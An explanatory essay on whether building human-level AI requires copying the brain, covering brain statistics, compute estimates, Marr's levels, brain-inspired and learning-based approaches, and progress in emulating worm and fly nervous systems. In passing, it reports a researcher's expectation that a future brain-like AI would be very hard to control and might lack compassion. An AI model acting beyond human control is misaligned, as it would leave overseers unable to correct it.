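# Brain-inspired and rationally designed AI: whether the brain must be copied, and what it shows about how hard intelligence is to build

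## Three ways to build a mind: copy one, design one, or train one

The human brain is the one system that everyone accepts as generally intelligent, able to learn and reason about almost any subject. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) have therefore looked to it for guidance from the start, but they disagree about how closely to follow it. Some would copy a brain in software, or at least borrow its working principles. Others would design a mind from an understanding of what thinking requires. A third group would write a simple learning procedure, give it data and computing power, and let the workings of the mind emerge through training.

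The field's history gives some support to each side, because a mistaken theory of the brain gave engineers a good start. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces many of today's most powerful AI systems back to that idea, but also quotes the science historian Matthew Cobb, who calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems work.

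The dispute involves two questions. The first is whether a machine must copy the brain to match it. The second is what the brain's size, its intricacy and the history that produced it show about how hard a mind is to build and how much computing that takes.

### The brain in numbers

A neuron is a cell that sends and receives signals. Signals arrive at its branches, the dendrites, and push the voltage across the cell's membrane up or down. If the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down a long fibre, the axon. At the far end, the pulse can release chemicals that cross a tiny gap and alter the voltage of the next cell. This junction is called a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, and neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's effect as a single number, its weight. Weights change with the activity of the cells on either side, and much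 of the brain's learning consists of such changes.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), Goriely traced this figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study used the same counting technique on the brains of five elderly women and found 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group did the later study, still defends the usual figure in a reply, *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters here, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), far more than a 30 percent error in the neuron count.

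The number of synapses is less certain and matters more. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. The common round figure, 100 trillion, is the low end of that range. An international consortium has mapped the whole fruit-fly brain, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. At 100 trillion, a human brain has about two million times as many connections.

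Neurons are slow compared with electronics, and most of them are quiet most of the time. Their maximum firing rate varies with the type of cell, though writers often give it as 200 spikes a second. A neuron needs a few thousandths of a second to recover after each spike, and *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that this rules out rates above 250 to 1,000 spikes a second. The average is far lower, at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second by AI Impacts' estimate. The main reason to believe such a low number is that higher rates would take too much energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many published recordings show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up active cells and miss silent ones, and the silent ones may be 90 percent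 of the total.

All of this runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice the draw of an LED bulb.

### Running a system and training it

Researchers usually compare brains with computers by counting arithmetic operations. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on ordinary computer numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Carlsmith's reference point in 2020 was the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and could perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough links to it, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith sets those needs aside to isolate one quantity, so a FLOP/s figure alone isn't enough to determine which real machine would be sufficient.

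Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system needs to run. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. The gap can be very large. ResNet-152, a program that labels photographs, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games against itself during training. A brain in everyday use is comparable to a running system. The biological equivalent of training is much less clear, and researchers disagree on whether to count one lifetime of learning or the whole of evolution.

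Most training today uses gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter of a system a little in the direction that lowers its error. Take a toy network with a single weight *w* that turns an input of 2 into an output of 2*w*, and suppose that the right output is 6. Let the error be the square of the miss, *E* = (2*w* − 6)². With *w* = 1 the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope of the error is d*E*/d*w* = 4(2*w* − 6), which at this point equals −16, so a larger *w* will mean a smaller error. The rule for one step is

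new *w* = *w* − η × d*E*/d*w*

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05 the weight moves from 1 to 1.8 and the error falls from 16 to 5.76. Another step takes the weight to 2.28 and the error down to about 2.07. A large network has billions of weights in many layers, and backpropagation, a method that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made influential in 1986, works out the slope for all of them together. Nobody has to know beforehand what the weights should be. It is enough to have an error that one can measure and a slope to follow.

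Evolution is also a search, though a cruder one. Genes mutate at random, and variants that help their carriers leave more offspring spread through the population. A mutation's value shows only in what happens to the animals that carry it, because nothing computes a slope beforehand to indicate which changes would help. Each change must also be useful immediately, because selection cannot favour a gene for a benefit many generations away. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a simplified example in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). If five genes for the parts of an eye each occurred independently in 20 percent of a population, only one animal in 3,125 would be born with all five. Complex organs therefore evolve piece by piece, and each piece must become common because it is useful on its own before other pieces can depend on it.

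### Marr's three levels

Much of the argument over copying the brain is about which aspect of it to copy. The vision neuroscientist David Marr supplied the standard vocabulary in 1982, when he described any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the task, meaning what the system works out and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure and how the system represents information. The implementation level is the physical material that carries out the procedure. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) urged AI researchers to adopt this vocabulary.

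The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarize Marr's example of a cash register. Its task is addition, which can be defined without mentioning any machine: adding zero changes nothing, and the order of the numbers does not affect the sum. Its algorithm is the one children learn at school, which starts from the rightmost digits and carries when a column comes to more than nine. Its implementation is wires and transistors. A child with a pencil follows the same algorithm using different parts. Someone who pushes two heaps of pebbles together and counts them performs the same task with a different algorithm.

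So a description at one level doesn't determine the levels beneath it. It is also possible to copy a lower level without understanding the ones above. A mechanic could duplicate a mechanical till wheel by wheel and get a machine that adds correctly, without understanding how carrying works in addition.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between the levels of algorithm and implementation. The scheme still works well enough for sorting the approaches to AI.

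### The four approaches

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain by scanning it and reproducing its neurons and synapses in software, in as much detail as turns out to be necessary. Its builders would not need a theory of how the brain thinks. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a detailed study of the idea in 2008 and estimated the computing power that each level of detail would require.

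Brain-inspired AI copies the brain's algorithms rather than its wiring. Its proponents study how the brain remembers or directs attention, for example, and then write software that works on the same principle. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) is the main statement of this position. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and his colleagues want to learn about the brain's goals and procedures, the upper two of Marr's levels, and care much less about the biological mechanism. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, would go further into the biology and look for software equivalents of some of the brain's signalling chemicals.

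In deliberate, or rational, design, the designer works out what each part of a mind has to accomplish and then builds something that accomplishes it, whether or not the brain does it that way. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is the fullest case for this approach among the works discussed here. He does study the human mind closely, to find out what its components are for. He also expects human designers to plan several new components together, which evolution could not do.

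General learning methods find the algorithm through training. Their best-known advocate is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers should stop building their own ideas about thinking into machines and build in only methods that can discover such ideas, chiefly search and learning. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020), Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield explain that people still choose the network's overall architecture, the learning rule and the cost function (the measure of error), while the detailed computation develops during training.

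Yudkowsky and Sutton are both willing to depart from the brain's way of doing things, but Yudkowsky thinks people must understand how a mind works in order to build it, whereas Sutton would leave that work to the machine. Real systems also mix the approaches. Convolutional networks, which recognise objects in pictures, get their weights from training, but their layered layout is a simplified version of what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends work on all three levels, on the grounds that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain will matter.

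### A blueprint and a measure

Even someone who rejects the brain as a blueprint can use it to estimate how much computing power would be enough for human-level intelligence. Carlsmith compares this to working out whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge across the local river. If the only existing bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. Carlsmith uses the brain in the same way. He judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough for human-level performance, given the right software, and his estimate doesn't require that software to resemble a brain.

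Yudkowsky also separates the two claims, and he draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the brain about how hard intelligence is to build. He denies that an AI must follow the human pattern, but he takes the brain's many specialised, interdependent subsystems as evidence that intelligence has no simple key. He advises builders to assume that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks".

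The reverse combination is just as consistent. Someone could believe that only copying a brain will ever work, and still think the brain's intricacy is weak evidence of how hard the job is, because copying a brain does not require understanding it. On this view, the difficulty lies in scanning the brain and building a large enough computer.

The brain is only a partial measure of how hard a mind is to build. Counting its synapses and spikes helps estimate how much compute a mind needs to run, but not how much work it takes to produce one in the first place. Similarly, counting the bricks in the old bridge doesn't show how long its builders took to design it or how many earlier bridges collapsed. Evidence about the work of producing a mind has to come from the processes that have done it, which are evolution, childhood and, more recently, training runs.

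## The case for taking principles from the brain

The best-known argument for brain-inspired AI treats building a mind as a search. In 2017, Hassabis and colleagues supposed that the space of possible designs for a human-level machine is vast and that working designs are probably very rare. The human brain was then the only proof that a working design existed, so they thought AI researchers should examine it closely.

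Proponents of taking principles from the brain expect neuroscience to help AI in two ways. First, it can provide new ideas. If neuroscientists find that a mechanism is critical to a mental ability, that mechanism becomes an excellent candidate for use in AI. Second, it can support existing methods. If an AI method performs less well than its inventors hoped, and neuroscientists then find the same method at the core of how the brain works, the inventors have a good reason to keep trying. One match between an AI method and the brain involves temporal-difference learning, in which a program improves its predictions by comparing each one with the next. The activity of the brain's dopamine neurons closely resembles the error signal that this method uses.

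Hassabis and colleagues treat biology as a guide that engineers are free to ignore. They write that, from an engineer's point of view, "what works is ultimately all that matters".

### Testing the argument

Few people would dispute that the space of possible designs is vast, but it is only a guess that working designs are rare, and the brain's value as a guide depends on that guess being right. Suppose one design in a million works, so that blind trial takes about a million attempts on average. Suppose also that a hint from neuroscience lets engineers discard 99.9 percent of all designs, including nine-tenths of the working ones. One in 10,000 of the remaining designs then works, which makes the search a hundred times shorter. If one design in ten worked from the start, blind trial would take only about ten attempts, and no hint could save much.

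In this example the hint is valuable even though most working designs look nothing like a brain. An existence proof shows that something is possible without showing that there is only one way to do it, and the argument doesn't depend on there being only one.

Engineers don't search blindly either, because gradient descent follows the slope of the error and can reach solutions that random trial would never find. But it only adjusts the weights inside an architecture that people have chosen, and good architectures might still be rare. There is mildly encouraging evidence that they aren't. Most leading language models (systems trained largely to predict text) use an architecture called the transformer, but several quite different ones, such as RWKV and Mamba, have come close to matching it. All of them learn in much the same way from similar text, so their success is only weak evidence about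 designs that differ more from the transformer.

A harder problem is working out which parts of the brain matter. The brain controls breathing and vomiting as well as thought, so knowing that it works as a whole doesn't show which features produce intelligence. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) strongly support the brain-inspired approach in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, but even they regard separating important details from disposable ones as its greatest challenge.

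Finding a method in the brain also counts in its favour, but failing to find it there is only weak evidence against it. Backpropagation, for example, needs error information from many layers away, whereas a synapse seems to change mainly in response to the two cells it joins. Hassabis and colleagues describe several proposals for how a brain might get a similar result by local means. Engineers used backpropagation without waiting for this question to be settled. If they had insisted on biological plausibility, they would have given up the method that now trains nearly every leading system.

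Hassabis and colleagues predict that ideas from neuroscience will become "increasingly indispensable" as AI approaches human level, though they don't name a result that would refute them. They thought the hardest challenge might be building an agent that plans at several levels, is truly creative, and can solve problems that defeat people. By 2026 AI was solving open problems in mathematics. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) observe with some regret that nearly all the investment behind such systems has gone into transformers trained on enormous fixed datasets. Neuroscience may deserve some credit for the transformer itself. But the prediction has done badly, at least in language and mathematics, since there is little sign that new findings about the brain drove the progress after 2017.

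### What machines lacked in 2017

The cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman made a related case in 2017, starting from psychology instead of neurons. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A DeepMind network trained for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for two hours. Later versions outscored the professional, but they also needed hundreds of hours of training.

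Lake and colleagues were just as interested in what happens when the goal changes. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, beat a friend by only a little, or teach the game to somebody else. The network would have needed retraining for each new goal. In their view, the person has built a model of how the game works that can serve many purposes, while the network has learned only which joystick movements tend to raise the score.

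A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person comes to the game with years of experience and the network comes with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. People never start from nothing, and a machine that is to learn like a person needs some equivalent of what they bring. They proposed these ingredients, and left open whether each is innate or learned:

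- Intuitive physics, such as a baby's expectation that objects are solid and continue to exist when hidden. Robots remain weak here, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* reports that none can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Language models discuss feelings fluently and may have formed internal representations of some emotions, but their later actions don't always fit the concern they express.
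- Compositionality, the ability to make new ideas by combining familiar parts. Writing software takes a good deal of this, and language models now write and debug working programs.
- Causal models, which explain events instead of only predicting them. Language models can reason well enough to do original mathematics, but they learned mostly from material that other people collected, with little chance to act on the physical world and see what followed.
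- Learning to learn, or using old tasks to master new ones faster. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, but it normally loses the lesson when the session ends.
- A combination of quick habits and slower planning. Go programs already combine a trained network with a search through future moves, and learned controllers fly racing drones at champion level, but each of these systems is a specialist.

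Some of these abilities, most clearly compositionality, have appeared in large general-purpose networks without anyone designing a module for them. This is consistent with what Lake and colleagues said about where the abilities come from, but it weakens the practical case for building the ingredients into future networks by hand, as they had hoped. The strongest evidence against them would be a system that had none of these ingredients and still learned Frostbite in minutes and switched goals on request. A system that plays well only after enormous amounts of practice would not count against them, because they never denied that AI could succeed in ways unlike human thought.

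### Animals first

In 2022, Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 researchers that included the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, wanted AI research to start with the abilities of animals. They followed the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that abstract reasoning was less than 100,000 years old and worked only because it was supported by much older skills of perception and movement. Those skills have been evolving for more than 500 million years. If Moravec was right, most of the work in building human-level AI is in matching what animals can do.

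Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in written conversation. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would work up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, mostly in simulation, using recordings of real animals as the standard. Zador and colleagues expected that success with one species would make the next much easier, since nearly all animals share the same core skills. They asked funders to support training in both neuroscience and AI, a computing facility shared in the way particle accelerators are, and more basic research on how neural circuits work together.

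Zador and colleagues respond to a common objection to brain-inspired AI, that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They point out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that planes serve a different purpose from birds' flight. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch how birds do it. This is a good argument for copying animals when building machines with an animal's abilities, but it is weaker for machines that prove theorems, which may be more like planes that carry cargo across an ocean.

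AI has since progressed in the opposite order to the one they proposed. It can pass professional exams and do original mathematics, but it still can't reliably clear a dinner table. This counts against the claim that abstract thought depends on sensorimotor skill. Language models may have gained that foundation indirectly, by training on text written by people with a lifetime of experience handling things, but even then, developers did not have to build an artificial mouse first.

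*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which grew out of a workshop of about seventy people in August 2025, argues more narrowly that scaling up current methods may keep producing gains but is unlikely, on its own, to close three gaps: dealing with the physical world, continuing to learn after training, and using less energy and data. For each gap it proposes principles from biology. The hippocampus, for example, records single episodes quickly, and the cortex slowly extracts general patterns from them, partly through replay during sleep. This lets an animal learn something today without overwriting what it learned last year. Current AI systems can look up stored documents, but this doesn't change what the model has learned.

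Another principle is layered control. A reflex keeps your gaze steady when your head moves, with a delay of about ten milliseconds, which is too short for the cortex to take part. New glasses make the reflex inaccurate. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, detects the error, corrects it over hours or days, and transfers the new setting to a faster circuit. Robot builders could use the same arrangement, with simple, provably safe controllers underneath and flexible learned ones above.

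If a robot learned to cook in unfamiliar kitchens using only more data and computing power, that would be strong evidence against this programme. The programme's timing is harder to test, because *NeuroAI and Beyond* says alternatives to the current approach will be needed whether it stalls in three years or in fifteen.

### Copying only the learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks engineers would need to take much less from the brain. In *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* (revised 2026), part of an online series, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the brain's volume learns from scratch. This includes the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the striatum beneath it, and the cerebellum. By his account, these regions' signals are at first no more useful to the animal than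 random ones, and become useful only through learning. Genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns.

The other tenth, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. *Two Subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026) explains how this part directs the rest by sending signals such as reward. With different rewards, similar learning algorithms could lead a squirrel to bury nuts and a person to seek status. Some innate circuits also trigger behavior without the learned parts of the brain. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes them run. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have attached this reflex to the visual cortex, because no gene can specify which cortical cells will come to represent a bird.

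A machine would also need some steering. Byrnes suggests a drive like curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps a built-in tendency to attend to people and language. He says a machine would not need compassion to be intelligent, since some highly capable people seem to have very little. That worries him because developers could easily leave compassion out.

If this picture is right, engineers could build such a machine without understanding an adult brain. The rule for gradient descent fits on one line, but it can produce billions of weights that the people who trained the network do not understand. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes compares the engineers' task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is far easier than understanding the trained network.

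Part of his evidence is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, even though different regions handle vision, language and planning. One learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this. He also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals in partly random combinations. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte of information, too little to record even a single yes-or-no choice about each cell's wiring, which would take about six gigabytes. A short genetic rule could still produce a regular pattern, but genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a comparable structure, so chance probably plays a part. Where the wiring is random, the cells downstream have to learn what the signals mean before they can use them.

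The evidence from newborns is less clear. Some researchers conclude that the cortex doesn't yet control a newborn's movements, as Byrnes would expect. But a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn, and scientists still argue over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue. Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from having assumed learning from scratch for years and found satisfying explanations for one fact after another. These explanations should count for less than the evidence about cells, since a resourceful theorist can often explain results that are already known.

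Many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, believe that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and Byrnes attributes the same view to Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors. This view fits the fact that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* cites evidence for the opposing view, including experiments in which researchers rerouted visual signals to the hearing region of ferrets' brains, and blind people whose visual regions learned to process echoes. These cases show that cortex can take on new work, but not that it starts with no useful content.

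The disagreement leaves engineers with two incompatible answers about how to set a network's starting weights. *NeuroAI and Beyond* treats the random starting weights of today's networks as a weakness, and would replace them with structure generated by something like a genetic programme. It notes that the visual cortex has edge detectors before any task-specific learning. Byrnes would start a cortex-like system with random weights, and he thinks some learning may happen in the womb.

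Byrnes's account would be in doubt if researchers found a useful behaviour that the cortex controls without having learned it, or an important function of the cortex that learning could not explain.

### An approach that nobody has found

In 2025 Byrnes used this account to forecast that language models will never become fully general, and that an undiscovered approach resembling the cortex's learning algorithm will overtake them. A fully general system, in his sense, could carry out large projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue. Groups of people do this unaided, so some algorithm must be capable of it. He guessed that the discovery was 5 to 25 years away. He thought that once the approach showed real promise, perhaps 30 person-years of research or fewer would take it well past human ability, on far less computing power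 than today's leading systems use. He hopes this happens later rather than sooner, because he expects such a system to be very hard to control.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found this approach already. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Many proofs, he adds, take a great deal of work to find but look elegant afterwards. These examples don't settle whether the cortex has a simple principle still to be discovered.

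Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered, and his main evidence is the cortex. It plainly works, but neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what its layers do, and none of those theories has produced a simulation that does anything impressive. His argument assumes that the cortex does something different in kind from the networks engineers already have. Some of his critics suspect that the cortex and transformers build predictive models of the world in roughly the same way. If so, language models may lack something closer to Byrnes's steering circuits, which engineers could add to existing systems.

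A better version of the objection is that inventions usually go through weak early forms, and an early form of something this powerful should earn money and attract rivals long before the finished version arrives. Byrnes expects the early forms to earn very little. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A cortex-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples. Most of the work was in getting such a program to the level of a skilled player, and going beyond that level took little more. Until the new system caught up, it would seem unimpressive next to language models. This pattern describes board games fairly well, but extending it to science or business is a guess.

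Recent events have most weakened another of Byrnes's claims, that imitation limits language models to roughly what people already know. At least in mathematics, models have passed that limit. Developers now also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models no longer learn only from human examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February challenge that gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions. By August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's language model Claude had produced what Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers.

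Running a company is a different sort of test because feedback comes slowly and no program can check each decision. In *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes still maintains that today's language models fall far short on long projects done alone, and that benchmarks obscure this. A language model that founded and ran a billion-dollar company by itself would prove him wrong. He wrote in 2025 that how far language models can go would probably be settled quite soon.

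## Copying the brain in software, and why a copy costs more than it must

On Byrnes's account, engineers would copy the brain's learning rules, and the system would learn the rest from experience. Whole brain emulation would instead copy an adult brain, including everything it has learned. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) would have the builders work from a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, rather than from a theory of thought. The builders would still need some theory to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the emulation is behaving properly.

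Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behaviour, while an emulation produces that behaviour through the same internal chain of causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if you asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

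Even a good emulation would soon diverge from the original brain, because brains are noisy and a circuit of only three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the emulation behave in ways the original might have.

### From tissue to software

Technicians would first preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The images must show the thinnest fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. A slice could also be lost, which would leave a gap in every fibre that ran through it.

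Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses. It sometimes merges two cells or splits one, so people have to check its work. Better software has cut the cost per neuron from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report, projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one.

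The next step, giving every part its properties, has caused the most trouble. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and how big it is, but very little about its receptors or about the ion channels that determine when a cell fires. Researchers may be able to infer some of this from the images, since in one region of mouse cortex the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. The rest has to be measured in living tissue, and a wrong guess can be hard to detect because different combinations of settings can produce the same activity. The model also needs rules for how synapses change so that it can form new memories.

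*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial network. But a scan leaves out the rule each neuron follows. Engineers know what an artificial unit does with its weights because they wrote the rule, while neuroscientists have to discover it for each type of neuron.

Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated world. In the simplest common model, a spiking neuron is a leaky container of charge that fires and resets at a fixed threshold. Simulating it takes roughly 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond of activity, while a model that follows the ion channels individually can take more than 1,000. For a brain the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the links between chips as tighter limits than arithmetic.

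### The unknown level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the compute needed to simulate a human brain at several levels of detail. Each level in the table includes everything above it. The years show when they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier date is based on trends in supercomputers and the later one on trends in ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | What the software tracks | FLOP/s | Affordable for $1 million |
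|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Firing of neurons and state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each small section of a cell | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| Protein complexes | States of proteins that have joined together | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
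| Distribution of complexes | Their locations inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| Single molecules | Position and motion of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The electrophysiology figure of 10²² operations a second, for instance, assumes 10¹⁵ small sections of cell, each updated 10,000 times a second at 1,000 operations per update. Both the estimates and the dates were rough. The earlier date of 2019 was too optimistic, because even in 2020, $1 million would have bought only about a hundred of the V100 chips Carlsmith cites. Their combined 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is a hundredth of what the spiking network needs.

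The computing power required rises by 25 orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom, but the amount of theory needed falls. Someone who models whole neurons must already know which of a neuron's properties are safe to leave out, whereas physicists already understand the mechanics of molecules well. In principle, a builder who doesn't know what to leave out could simulate the brain in more detail, but no foreseeable computer could run a simulation at the lowest levels.

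Nobody knows which level of detail is enough, because nobody knows where the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the fine detail underneath. A computer has it, since you can predict what a program will do from its bits without following the electric currents in the chip. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies affect large ones. The brain could have scale separation at the synapse, with a simple rule replacing all the chemistry. But stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small events can have large effects. If the brain had no scale separation at all, emulation would be infeasible.

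At a workshop they held in Oxford in 2007, Sandberg and Bostrom asked the experts how much detail a brain emulation would need. Most answers fell between the spiking network and the metabolome, and the computing power needed varies by a factor of ten million across that range. Two participants thought that the first emulations might have to include protein complexes or their locations. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved. They propose measuring small animals in as much detail as possible to find out which details a model needs to behave correctly.

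### A worm with 302 neurons

The obvious animal to start with is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of tracing fibres by hand. In 2004 a Japanese group presented a virtual worm that responded to a poke on the head. The group didn't know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that gave the right response. OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, built a detailed body and a simulated nervous system that can make it crawl. Signals in that model pass from the neurons to the body, but not back.

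David Dalrymple, who was working on a worm project, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, when a researcher who builds worm simulations reviewed the attempts in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*. BAAIWorm, released in 2024, is one of the most advanced models. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons and 96 muscles, and its simulated worm senses its surroundings and zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Its makers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from five representative cells, extended the settings to the other cells by grouping them by function, and then adjusted the synapses until the overall activity resembled that of real worms. The model doesn't reproduce a worm's other behaviour, such as learning to avoid a smell it associates with harm.

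The worm's wiring diagram leaves out too much to make an accurate copy of its nervous system, even though a home computer could easily run one. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the diagram predicted, because neurons also influence one another with chemicals released outside the synapses. Individual worms also differ, and up to half of the synaptic connections in one may be missing or different in another. The 1986 diagram combined parts of several animals.

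These failures show that a wiring diagram is not enough to simulate a worm. They don't show that a simulation based on full measurements would also fail, because nobody has made those measurements. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. According to the Asterisk essay, faster microscopes and brighter fluorescent markers have now made the task feasible, but it would require recordings from thousands of worms. That number is consistent with a separate result, in which a network trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Its rate of improvement suggested that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

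### Flies, mice and people

The fruit-fly map has led to better results than the worm's. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned it into a model of more than 127,000 neurons, all of the simple leaky kind. They fitted only one number, which sets how strongly every synapse acts. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube fired, as they do in a real fly. The model agreed with experiments on 91 percent of 164 predictions.

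So wiring alone can predict a good deal, at least in the feeding and grooming circuits that provided most of the tests. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them. The model also has no electrical junctions between cells, no learning, and hardly any of the slower chemical signals. Shiu calls it extremely simplified. It predicts how particular groups of neurons respond, but it does not control a virtual fly's everyday behavior.

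Lappalainen and colleagues instead modeled the fly's visual system by combining measured wiring with training. They kept the wiring for about 45,000 neurons and used training to set the unknown properties, until the model could detect movement in film clips. Its cells developed the same direction preferences as a real fly's. Training could fill in properties that microscopy had not revealed only because the researchers already knew that the circuit detects motion. Nobody could specify the task so precisely for most of the human brain.

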